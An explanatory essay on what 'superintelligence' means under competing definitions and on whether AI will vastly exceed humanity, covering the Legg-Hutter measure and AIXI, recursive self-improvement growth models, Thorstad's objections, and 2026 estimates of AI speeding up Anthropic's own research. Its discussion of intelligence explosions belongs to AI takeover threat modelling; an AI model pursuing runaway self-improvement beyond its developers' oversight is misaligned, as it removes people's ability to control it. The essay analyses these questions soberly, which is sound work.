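# What "superintelligence" means, and whether AI will become vastly more capable than humans

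## What "smarter", "more capable" and "superintelligent" mean

Superintelligence is hypothetical intelligence far above the human level in nearly all kinds of mental work. The word usually refers to artificial intelligence (AI), although EA Forum's *Superintelligence* also allows for genetically enhanced living beings. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s. For most of the time since then, both superintelligence and machines about as able as a person were speculative. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly at Google DeepMind, examines what might come after human-level general AI, which it observes that many of the largest AI organisations now treat as a concrete target for the next decade.

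People who take the prospect of superintelligence seriously disagree about how far AI would surpass humans and how much the size of the gap matters. Some expect machines so far ahead that human judgement and labour would add nothing to their work. Others think that slow experiments, scarce resources and human institutions would hold back even a very able system. Some writers would drop the concept altogether, and some worry about systems only modestly ahead of people. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it comes from the vocabulary, because two people can agree that "AI will surpass humans" while one means a program that beats any single specialist and the other means a program that beats all of humanity working together.

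### Intelligence, capability and power

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and reduced them to one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, and an environment is any task or situation it might face. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of whatever faculties an agent has, including ones that people lack, so their definition doesn't list memory, reasoning, creativity or the other faculties that definitions of intelligence usually include. A machine can therefore count as intelligent without working the way a human does.

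A restaurant cook's intelligence shows in how well she copes with whatever turns up, such as a new menu, a broken dishwasher or a supplier who stops delivering. Her capability is what she can do at a particular task with the equipment and time she has, such as serving dinner for forty in two hours on one stove. A second stove raises her capability but not her intelligence. Power is the ability to change the world as one wants. The restaurant's owner may be unable to cook, but he decides what it serves, whom it employs and whether it closes, because he holds the lease and the bank account. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be software about as good as a typical person at most of the restaurant's mental work, from menus and stock orders to accounts and complaints, and at the mental work of a law office or a school.

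A machine could be more intelligent than every person without being more powerful than any government, and an unimpressive machine could hold a great deal of power if people gave it control. How far ability turns into power is one of the main points of dispute, and defining superintelligence to include power assumes an answer.

AGI has no agreed meaning either, and some definitions require ability well above the typical person's. Genewein and colleagues use the term for roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is a much higher bar than matching the median person. The paper also cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to count AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems can generate at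 least $100 billion in profits. Profit depends on customers, competitors and law as well as on what a system can do, so that test measures something closer to market position. The essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) distinguishes weak AGI, which has average human ability across many tasks, from full AGI, which can do everything the most capable people do without help or oversight. Full AGI would already meet some definitions of superintelligence.

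### What a claim of superiority has to fix

Whether a machine is better than humans depends on which humans it is compared with. The comparison group might be typical adults, the best living specialist, a large company, or humanity as a whole. The choice matters because groups do things that no member could do alone. People in a group can divide the work, check each other, and carry on when others tire or die.

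The claim also needs a margin, because "better" covers both a chess program that wins 51 games in 100 and one that never loses. Familiar measures of human ability are little help in estimating that margin. An IQ score only places a person relative to other people, which is why Legg and Hutter rejected it for machines, some of which might outperform others by many orders of magnitude. Percentiles likewise can't measure how far ahead a system is once it has passed everybody.

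Capability also includes breadth, the range of tasks a system can do. Pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades. IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov, but Legg and Hutter point out that if somebody changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player and Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. One proposal in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* therefore splits general ability into two measures, the distribution of tasks an agent can solve and the average difficulty of the tasks it can reach.

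The comparison also depends on time and tools, which are the hardest part to settle. People with computers, textbooks and laboratories can do far more than people without them, so the human level rises as tools improve. In the extreme case, Genewein and colleagues argue, humans could in principle match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then giving it the task. A fair comparison therefore has to limit the time and tools that humans get. It also has to specify how many copies of the AI system run and how fast, since a system might run as one copy or a million, at one speed or a hundred times that. Genewein and colleagues explicitly count millions of instances acting in parallel as a possible form of a single superintelligence.

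### The definitions, from 1965 to 2026

Discussions of superintelligence usually start with the mathematician Irving John Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though often dated to 1965, the copyright year of the volume in which it appeared). It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in organism.earth's collection of Good quotations). The definition compares the machine with a single person, even the cleverest. Good's argument depends on the definition covering all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of them, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better than any person at designing machines, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Good doesn't specify how large a margin counts as "far", or how much time and what tools the person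 or machine may use.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the definition that later writers repeat most. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he applied the word to any mind that does far better than humans at cognitive work in "virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually all" is a weaker requirement than Good's, which covers everything. "Humans" is also less specific than Good's "any man however clever", because it could mean individuals or people in organisations. The EA Forum entry specifies individuals by requiring that a superintelligence vastly exceed "any human".

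Bostrom also distinguished three forms that superintelligence might take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so well that the whole far outperforms any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks better, roughly as people think better than chimpanzees, who could not catch up if given more time. Computers offer a fairly direct route to the first two. Genewein and colleagues list advantages of digital systems that grow with computing power, including faster processing, lossless copying of a program and everything it has learned, and high-bandwidth sharing of experience between copies. It is harder to say what would produce quality. Quality is also harder to recognise than speed, which can be timed, because it shows only on problems that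 no amount of human work would solve.

Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, have used a five-step scale for performance on a given class of problems. A subhuman system does worse than most people, and a par-human one does about as well. A weakly superhuman system always beats most people and usually beats the best. A strongly superhuman system beats everybody by a significant margin, and an optimal one leaves no room for improvement. On this scale, a superintelligence is strongly superhuman or optimal at every cognitive task. The "optimal" step covers a case that Good's definition overlooks. A careful child can force a draw at noughts and crosses against any opponent, so no machine can "far surpass" the child at that game, but this should not disqualify a machine from being called superintelligent.

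This scale usually comes with a further condition that the system be efficient relative to humans, meaning that no person or group can predictably improve on its estimates or plans. The system may still be wrong about next year's wheat harvest, for example, but nobody could tell beforehand whether its estimate was too high or too low. Because the condition includes groups, it sets a much higher standard than Good's clever man.

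In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which has become a common reference for researchers. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the levels. Level 1, "Emerging", covers chatbots with broad but inconsistent ability. Level 2 requires performance at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, Level 3 the 90th and Level 4 the 99th. Level 5, "Superhuman", requires performance above all humans, or above 100% of them, as *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) puts it. This highest level compares the system with individual people and doesn't specify a margin, so it would include both a system slightly better than the best person at each task and one a thousand times better.

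Morris and colleagues also judge systems by what they can do, whether or not anyone uses them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that they do this because legal, ethical and safety obstacles, which are not technical, can keep a capable system out of use. Their approach separates capability from power, which a $100 billion profit test does not do. Their measure of breadth is coarser, with only two categories, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five levels of generality instead. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, an agent reaches the fourth level when it can operate across the majority of human cognitive task domains. The objection has force for the most capable systems, because "virtually all tasks" and "most tasks" both count as general, yet a system that was superhuman at most tasks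 might still need people for the rest.

Measures based on human performance work less well above the human level. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the Levels, compares systems with the important aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match. That suits its purpose, but it is little help in measuring a system that already matches them all. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) scores systems on ten axes, such as planning, memory and autonomy, and combines the scores in a weighted geometric mean, so one very weak axis drags down the total. It converts a raw score *r* on each axis to a mark from 0 to 1 using (*r* − *L*)/(*U* − *L*), capped at 1, where *L* is a lower anchor and *U* is an upper anchor, such as the performance of an expert team. If *U* is the expert team's result, a system that only equals that result gets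 the same mark on that axis as one that doubles it. Genewein and colleagues say that measuring general intelligence in the superhuman range with any finite, practical benchmark is an unsolved problem.

*Keep the Future Human* uses a larger comparison group, defining superintelligence as able to perform intellectual feats beyond any human "or even collection of humans". At minimum, it suggests picturing a large number of AGIs, each well above the top human expert, running at a hundred times human speed with enormous memory and excellent coordination. This combines Bostrom's three forms. The essay also calls such a system unpredictable by definition, but the definition doesn't require it to be unpredictable in every respect. For example, a spectator can predict that a strong chess program will win without being able to predict its moves.

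Genewein and colleagues set the most specific bar. They use "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) to mean a system that reliably outperforms hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology and culture of 2010. The system should also be perhaps ten or more times faster. Choosing 2010 keeps the bar from moving, since nobody starting then could build a superintelligence within ten years and hand it the task. Twenty thousand experts, for example, would put 200,000 person-years into the problem, and the system would have about a year to beat their result.

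By "collective" the authors mean the best that a well-coordinated group drawn from the whole human population could achieve, whether that group is a crowd or one outstanding individual. Real organisations fall short of this ideal, so the bar is higher than "better than Toyota" or "better than a large university". But the 2010 experts lack tools that a present-day research organisation has, including AI systems, so a system could clear the bar and still lose to such an organisation. The authors state the bar less exactly elsewhere, as "large organizations of humans" in the abstract and as thousands of experts over a period of years in the summary, so the figures are best read as an illustration of scale. They also considered, but did not adopt, a stricter "human obsolescence" test, which a system passes when it does as well alone as with a large group of people.

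Some participants in online debates about AI risk have proposed the term "overwhelming superintelligence" for a system so much smarter than humanity as a whole that people would need to change to a comparable degree to keep up with it, perhaps by enhancing their own minds or by relying on carefully controlled weaker AI. They wanted a new term because people have come to use "superintelligence" more loosely, in marketing and everyday talk, for systems that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. A clumsy phrase may keep its meaning longer because nobody else wants to use it.

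The same debates also raised a problem with the adjective. Whether a system overwhelms its opponents depends on their defences as well as on its intelligence, so a system of modest intelligence could overwhelm a poorly defended world. "Humanity as a whole" is also ambiguous. It could mean all the intelligence that eight billion people possess, or the much smaller part that they manage to coordinate. A machine could exceed the coordinated part long before it exceeded the total.

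### A formal measure, and its maximum

Every definition so far uses people as the yardstick. Legg and Hutter wanted one that would not, and turned their informal definition into a formula. They start from a cycle. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well things are going; the agent replies with an action; the environment responds, and so on. A game of chess fits the scheme, with a reward at the end for a win, and so does a day's work in the restaurant. For an agent π (the Greek letter stands for its way of choosing actions) the score is

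$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

*E* is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program could describe, including those with chance events. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so they don't need a separate rule for weighing early rewards against late ones. *K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. The formula multiplies the agent's expected reward in each environment by a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity, then adds up the results.

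Some such weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. This one reflects Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. For example, the intelligent answer for the number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, even though a contrived polynomial fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

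The measure gives sensible results in simple cases. Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one of infinitely many environments and a fairly complex one. A basic program that records which actions have worked, and usually repeats them, scores higher because it gains a little in a great many environments. The formula does not include the amount of computation a system uses. Legg and Hutter argue that a rat that could solve problems as well as a human would be as intelligent as a human, and that its smaller brain would not make it more intelligent.

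The weights also have a drawback, which is that simple environments dominate the score. Suppose one environment takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 30. The first counts for 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times as much, so a gain of one hundredth of a point in it adds about ten thousand times as much to the score as a perfect result in the second. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determines an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Curing a disease or running a company presumably involves a very complex environment, which would barely affect the score. Genewein and colleagues mention restricting the set to tasks of present and future human interest as a remedy, but they note that a strict cut would void many of the mathematical guarantees.

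A second difficulty is that the score depends on the machine used to measure program length, since a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Legg and Hutter expected a switch between simple machines to make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. But in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) considered unlucky or adversarial choices of machine and concluded that the Legg-Hutter score is "entirely subjective". Their examples show that the formula doesn't give one objective number, though not that ordinary choices of machine would substantially reorder the rankings.

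The score nevertheless has a maximum, which is attained by an exactly defined agent called AIXI. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as possible, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation, it updates those probabilities. It then considers every possible sequence of future events and its own actions, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No agent does better on average across all environments when simpler ones count for more, although a specialist may beat AIXI in a particular environment.

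Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out its calculation. Finding the complexity of an environment means finding the shortest program that describes it, which requires ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of those never finish running, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. Legg and Hutter add that even if all the complexities were known, the sum over all possible futures would be far too long to calculate.

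Genewein and colleagues write of approximating AIXI "from below" with more and more powerful systems. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, show that a program can in principle approach near-ideal agents in this way, but not AIXI itself. No program can issue a series of provisional answers that eventually settles on AIXI's choice, even if nobody needs to know when it has settled. One reason is that two actions may have exactly equal value, and no such program can detect the tie, although it does not matter which of them the agent takes. The other is that the standard definition of future value over an endless horizon in effect assumes that the agent survives forever. If one changes that definition and accepts an agent whose choices come within some small margin of the best, such a program exists.

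*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) had already described a computable variant that outperforms any other agent held to the same limits on running time and program length. But methods of this sort are far from practical because they need enormous computing power. Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to achieve only linear gains in intelligence.

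Legg and Hutter's measure has a maximum score but no known human score, so it can't be used to work out how far AI could exceed people. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well a person would score. They thought people would do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, and they accepted that some learning algorithms might even score higher than people.

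### One system under several definitions

Suppose an AI system beats every individual expert at every cognitive task by a wide margin. It would still lose to an institute of 10,000 coordinated specialists who had ten years and the technology of 2010 to solve one hard problem, such as designing a new kind of power plant. If the system does ten times as much work as a good expert, it would do 100 expert-years of work in ten years, while the institute would do 100,000.

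| Definition | Comparison group | Does the system qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Good: ultraintelligent machine | Any one person | Yes |
| Bostrom: superintelligence | "Humans", not specified | Yes if they count singly, no if institutions count |
| Five-step scale, with the efficiency condition | Every person and every group | No |
| Levels of AGI, Level 5 | Every individual | Yes |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Any person or collection of people | No |
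| Genewein and colleagues: ASI | Tens of thousands of experts, ten years, 2010 technology | No |
| Overwhelming superintelligence | Humanity as a whole | No |

The Legg-Hutter measure has no row because it gives a number but no threshold. Genewein and colleagues use it as a background idea. Intelligence on that measure is a continuum, which they take as a reason not to draw the line between AGI and ASI very precisely. They only need the two points to be far apart.

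Several of the verdicts change if the company runs a thousand copies of the system. If the copies cooperate without loss, they get through as much work as the whole institute, and each copy is also better than any of the institute's members. Together they should outperform the institute, even though no copy has become more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues note that this could fail because larger groups need more coordination, returns may diminish quickly, and some problems can't be split into parts for many workers to tackle at once. They regard it as an open question how an AI group's ability grows with its size. Going from "better than any expert" to "better than any institute" might therefore only require renting more computers, or it might be much harder.

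### Four strengths of the claim

The weakest form of the claim that AI will become superintelligent is that AI systems will become better than any person at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such a system would reach Level 5, but it would meet Good's definition only if it far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Evidence for the claim would come from contests between AI systems and the best specialists in each field. The claim could be true even if large organisations of people still did many things better than any machine.

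A stronger claim is that AI will become better than any organisation, including the largest companies and whole research fields. Genewein and colleagues use this standard, but limit the organisation to tools available in 2010. Evidence for this claim would have to come from an AI system, or a group of them, doing over months or years what otherwise takes a staff of thousands, rather than from contests with individuals.

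A still stronger claim is that AI will become better than humanity combined, meaning better than the best that all people could do if they coordinated well and used every tool except the AI in question. The vast-gap view requires at least this, since it holds that AI will end up very far ahead of humanity's combined ability. Humanity has never worked on a single problem as one coordinated body, so the claim can't be tested directly, and the case for it has to rest on argument and extrapolation.

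The strongest claim is that machine ability has no practical upper bound, meaning that it would keep rising until the remaining limits made no difference to any task people care about. Genewein and colleagues reject the extreme version of this claim, in which a superintelligence could do anything at all, because physics, computation and incomplete knowledge constrain every system. AIXI doesn't settle the milder version, because it is an upper limit that no physical machine can reach and doesn't show how capable a physical machine can become.

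## The view that the gap will be vast

The best-known defenders of the vast-gap view, that AI will end up far ahead of humanity as a whole, are Bostrom and two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares put the case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its first chapter, *Humanity's Special Power*, discusses whether there is a practical limit to how smart something can get. They treat intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it towards an outcome. The view starts from the fact that this description doesn't refer to people. On this view, the human level is just where one species happens to be, and there is no reason to expect machines to stop there.

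### Why human ability may be a low bar

Bostrom suggests that humans are probably the stupidest species that could have started a technological civilisation, because if much less intelligence had been enough, some earlier species would have done it first. Hominid brains grew over millions of years, but farming, cities, writing and science all appeared within roughly the last twelve thousand years, too short a time for evolution to have improved the brain much.

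The timing is less exact than it sounds, since *Homo sapiens* spent most of its 300,000 years or so without farming. The argument also places people near the bottom of the range of intelligence without showing how far the range extends above them. It does undercut a common reason for expecting little room above us, which is that a mind capable of physics and symphonies must be close to the best there can be.

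A second argument starts from the brain's physical constraints. Brain size is limited because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. The adult brain runs on about 20 watts, and Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while ordinary processors go through billions of cycles in that time. Engineers can fill a warehouse with chips and supply it with 100 megawatts, the power consumption of five million brains. But these figures only compare hardware, and a neuron does more in one firing than a transistor does in one switch. A larger brain doesn't guarantee greater intelligence either, as sperm whales have brains about five times as large as ours. A stronger version of the argument is that the human mind evolved within tight limits on size, energy and speed, and it would be odd if the best mind possible within those limits were also nearly the best possible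 without them.

The argument people remember compares humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is only about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, yet humans have been to the Moon and now determine where chimpanzees can survive in the wild. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) also argues from the fossil record that minds did not become steeply harder to improve as they approached the human level. If they had, the later steps should have taken evolution far longer than the earlier ones, but the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", but thinks a fuller analysis reaches roughly the same conclusion.

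The usual objection is that culture explains much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. A person who grew up alone would invent very little, and modern technology depends on language and on knowledge accumulated over thousands of generations. On this account, the changes in the brain mattered so much because they made cumulative culture possible. A lineage can cross that threshold only once, and AI systems trained on human writing start out past it. Defenders can answer that no chimpanzee could have foreseen the threshold, so there may be others that people can't foresee, but that is only a possibility. As a single case, the comparison shows that a modest change in a brain can have enormous effects, but it is weak evidence that the next modest change would.

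### What machines gain from being digital

The case for a vast gap rests on more than better thinking. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital systems have over brains, all of which grow with computing power.

AI systems can take in and produce information faster than people, and a current language model can take in several books in seconds. They can also speed up their internal processing by running each step faster or by running more lines of thought in parallel. Their working memory can be far larger than a person's, and today's systems have already memorised large parts of the internet. A program can move to a better computer, possibly while it is running, whereas a person keeps the same brain for life. A program can also be copied exactly, along with everything it has learned. Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning,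 but duplicating a trained program takes only as long as copying a file. Many instances can pool their experience, and identical ones can even directly share the changes that learning makes to them. Sharing has limits, because a record of somebody else's decisions doesn't always contain what a system needs to learn to make its own.

Speed and copying alone would have large effects. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a system exactly as good as one competent researcher, at 50 times human speed, for all 168 hours of the week rather than a person's 40. Each copy does the work of 210 researchers, so together they do 2.1 million researcher-years of work in a year. Genewein and colleagues' threshold for superintelligence came to roughly 200,000 person-years, which the copies would match in about five weeks. This assumes that the work divides perfectly, that no copy has to wait for an experiment,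 and that 10,000 identical copies don't all get stuck at the same point. The result is therefore an upper limit on the gain from speed and copying, and it leaves out any gain in quality.

The number of copies could also rise quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware improves about 1.5-fold a year, spending on it grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Multiplied together, these increase effective computing power roughly tenfold a year. If that rate held for ten more years, a hypothetical they offer, there could be more copies of each system running today than there are people alive.

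Genewein and colleagues also mention disadvantages for AI. Brains use analogue computation, which could in principle need less energy than digital computation. They also cite Neil Lawrence's argument that people take in and give out information so slowly that they must build compact, deep models of the world, while a machine with fast connections might never need to. Training on human writing seems to give machines some of those models anyway, though perhaps not enough. On balance, Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if you count collectives of AI systems.

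### Recursive improvement and its growth law

Yudkowsky turned Good's idea of an intelligence explosion into a question about returns. When people use computing power and research to improve a mind, the better mind does more and better research, and he asks how much further improvement that research produces. Humans have used the gains from farming, science and computers for many things, but never to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. He therefore thinks AI growth should be much steeper than the human record suggests.

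He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. With *k* below 1, the reaction levels off. When the team pulled a control rod out far enough to raise *k* to 1.0006, the neutron count doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down. It would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k* if a small fraction of the neutrons hadn't come out late. Likewise, an AI system that had to wait for new chip factories would improve more slowly than one that could rewrite its own software, even if each round of improvement brought the same gain. Yudkowsky uses the reactor only to explain the idea and doesn't claim that minds work the same way.

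A simple growth law makes the idea easier to calculate with:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = c\,I^{p}$$

*I* is the level of AI ability, *t* is time and *c* sets the overall pace. The exponent *p* measures how strongly present ability feeds into further improvement. If *p* is 1, a system twice as able improves twice as fast, which gives steady exponential growth. As ability rises, the percentage growth rate falls if *p* is below 1 and increases if *p* is above 1. The table starts from *I* = 1 with *c* = 1 per year.

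| Exponent | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 9 |
| *p* = 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 |
| *p* = 1.5 | 4 | Infinite | – |

No real quantity becomes infinite, so with *p* = 1.5 the law must break down before the second year ends, when physical limits or something else takes over. Defenders of the view only need the law to hold until AI is vastly more capable than humans.

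They don't strictly need *p* to exceed 1 either. With *p* = 0.5, ability still reaches a thousand times its starting level after 61 years, compared with about seven years for *p* = 1. A high exponent matters for the claim that the gap will open suddenly, but the gap could still become vast eventually with a low one, as long as nothing else stops the growth.

In Bostrom's version, the rate of improvement is the design effort going into a system, which he calls "optimisation power", divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each further unit of improvement takes. If the AI does most of the design work, that effort grows in proportion to *I*. Then *p* is 1 if recalcitrance stays constant. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to *I*, the two cancel and growth is only linear. In Bostrom's explosive case, which a *Summary* of the debate quotes, recalcitrance is "declining as the inverse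 of system power", so *p* is 2. In his model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level just before month 18 and then becomes infinite.

Nobody has measured *p* well, partly because *I* has no agreed unit. Growth that is exponential on one scale is linear on a scale that counts doublings, so a change of units can turn a *p* of 1 into a *p* of 0. The Legg-Hutter score has a maximum, so it can't grow without limit. The past is also a poor guide, because human researchers did nearly all the work, and because staff, computing power and AI ability grew together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The companies with the best data publish little of it. A rough estimate of *p* isn't enough, because after four years *I* reaches about 29 if *p* is 0.9 and about 165 if *p* is 1.1. At 1.1 it also becomes infinite after ten years, which never happens at 0.9.

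### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a sound concept and that machines may come close to the human level. But in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that no one has given good reason to expect accelerating growth to continue until machines are orders of magnitude beyond people. Fast growth often stops. A well-known model from 1960 extrapolated the world's population to infinity in 2026.

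Thorstad mainly argues that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it yielded fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years or so, while the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen. He thinks better researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than from whoever works on them.

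Thorstad is right about diminishing returns, but his semiconductor example shows why they don't settle the matter. Chips kept improving exponentially for four decades while research productivity fell, because companies kept adding people and money. In recursive improvement, each advance would supply more research labour. Diminishing returns lower *p*, and whether they lower it below 1 depends on how fast that labour grows. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns. He replies, correctly, that even a mild decline compounds over many rounds.

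Yudkowsky next considers bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. He replies that an intelligent agent looks for ways around obstacles, unlike uranium in a reactor, which can't remove the control rods that slow its reaction. This reply is persuasive when there is a substitute for whatever is scarce, but less so when the bottleneck is a factory that takes three years to build. Still, a tenfold speedup in research would be a very large change, even if research then stopped accelerating.

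Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. If intelligence had kept up with transistor counts, computers would be 33 million times more intelligent than they were in 1972. The choice of units is again a problem for this argument. On the usual chess scale, each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents to produce a measure that grows exponentially. The length of task that AI systems can complete half the time, as measured by the evaluation group METR, now does, though it's debatable whether twice the task length means twice the intelligence.

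Thorstad's objection to the positive case is the hardest to answer. David Chalmers proposed that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which would keep *p* at 1 or above. His evidence was that Alan Turing differed only modestly from an average person but designed a computer. Thorstad points out that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that plenty of people more intelligent than Turing couldn't have done what he did. The chimpanzee comparison has a similar weakness, because a curve's path can't be predicted from one point. Supporters of the view therefore need measurements of AI research itself.

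### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the most careful attempt so far to estimate the loop's strength. They ask whether AI progress would accelerate even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stayed fixed. Their condition for the loop to sustain itself is that the product of three quantities is more than 1, which plays the same role as *p* > 1.

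The first quantity is the return on research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the authors set it to 1. The second is how strongly AI capability responds to better algorithms, which they put at 6.5 using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The last is how much a more capable model adds to research effort. They have almost no direct evidence for this, so they calculate how large it would have to be. Since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, each extra point on the index, such as the one-point gain from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, would have to make research about 15% more productive.

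To compare this with actual progress, they use the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) to Opus 4.8. They assume AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and a fourfold one by the end, as Anthropic staff reported in a survey. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, or roughly three fifths of what the loop requires. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But 9% is an average over a period in which the benefit was rising, so the latest points may have added more. In a METR (2026) note, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

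The loop might also speed up for a while and then stall. If AI improves only one of two processes that training needs, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost. Some components also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples, because people in the field have noticed that agents mostly find easy improvements, the low-hanging fruit.

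Anthropic was less sure of its figures in private than in public. Its risk report published in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR, which read both versions, finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed their early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

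METR's larger study came out on the same day, 5 November. Its staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their estimate that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but calls that figure uncertain. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the coming year.

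The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* states. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details would help others go faster. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) discusses the redactions alongside Anthropic's stock market flotation that same month, which gave the company a financial interest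 in how the findings looked.

Taken at face value, the study supports both sides. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, yet models improved only about twice as fast. Some of the difference must come from exaggeration and some from the best model arriving late in the period, but diminishing returns probably explain some of it too. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, finds the same reasoning alarming because, if research gets harder as it goes and AI doesn't directly supply more chips or data, doubling the overall pace must have taken far more than twice the research work. That is a good reason to think AI is already contributing a great deal, but it relies on the steep diminishing returns that Thorstad describes.

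A twofold acceleration also doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. A tool that doubled researchers' output once, with no further acceleration, would produce the same figure. To test this, a company would have to hold staff and computing power fixed and see whether the pace kept rising, but no leading company is holding them fixed.

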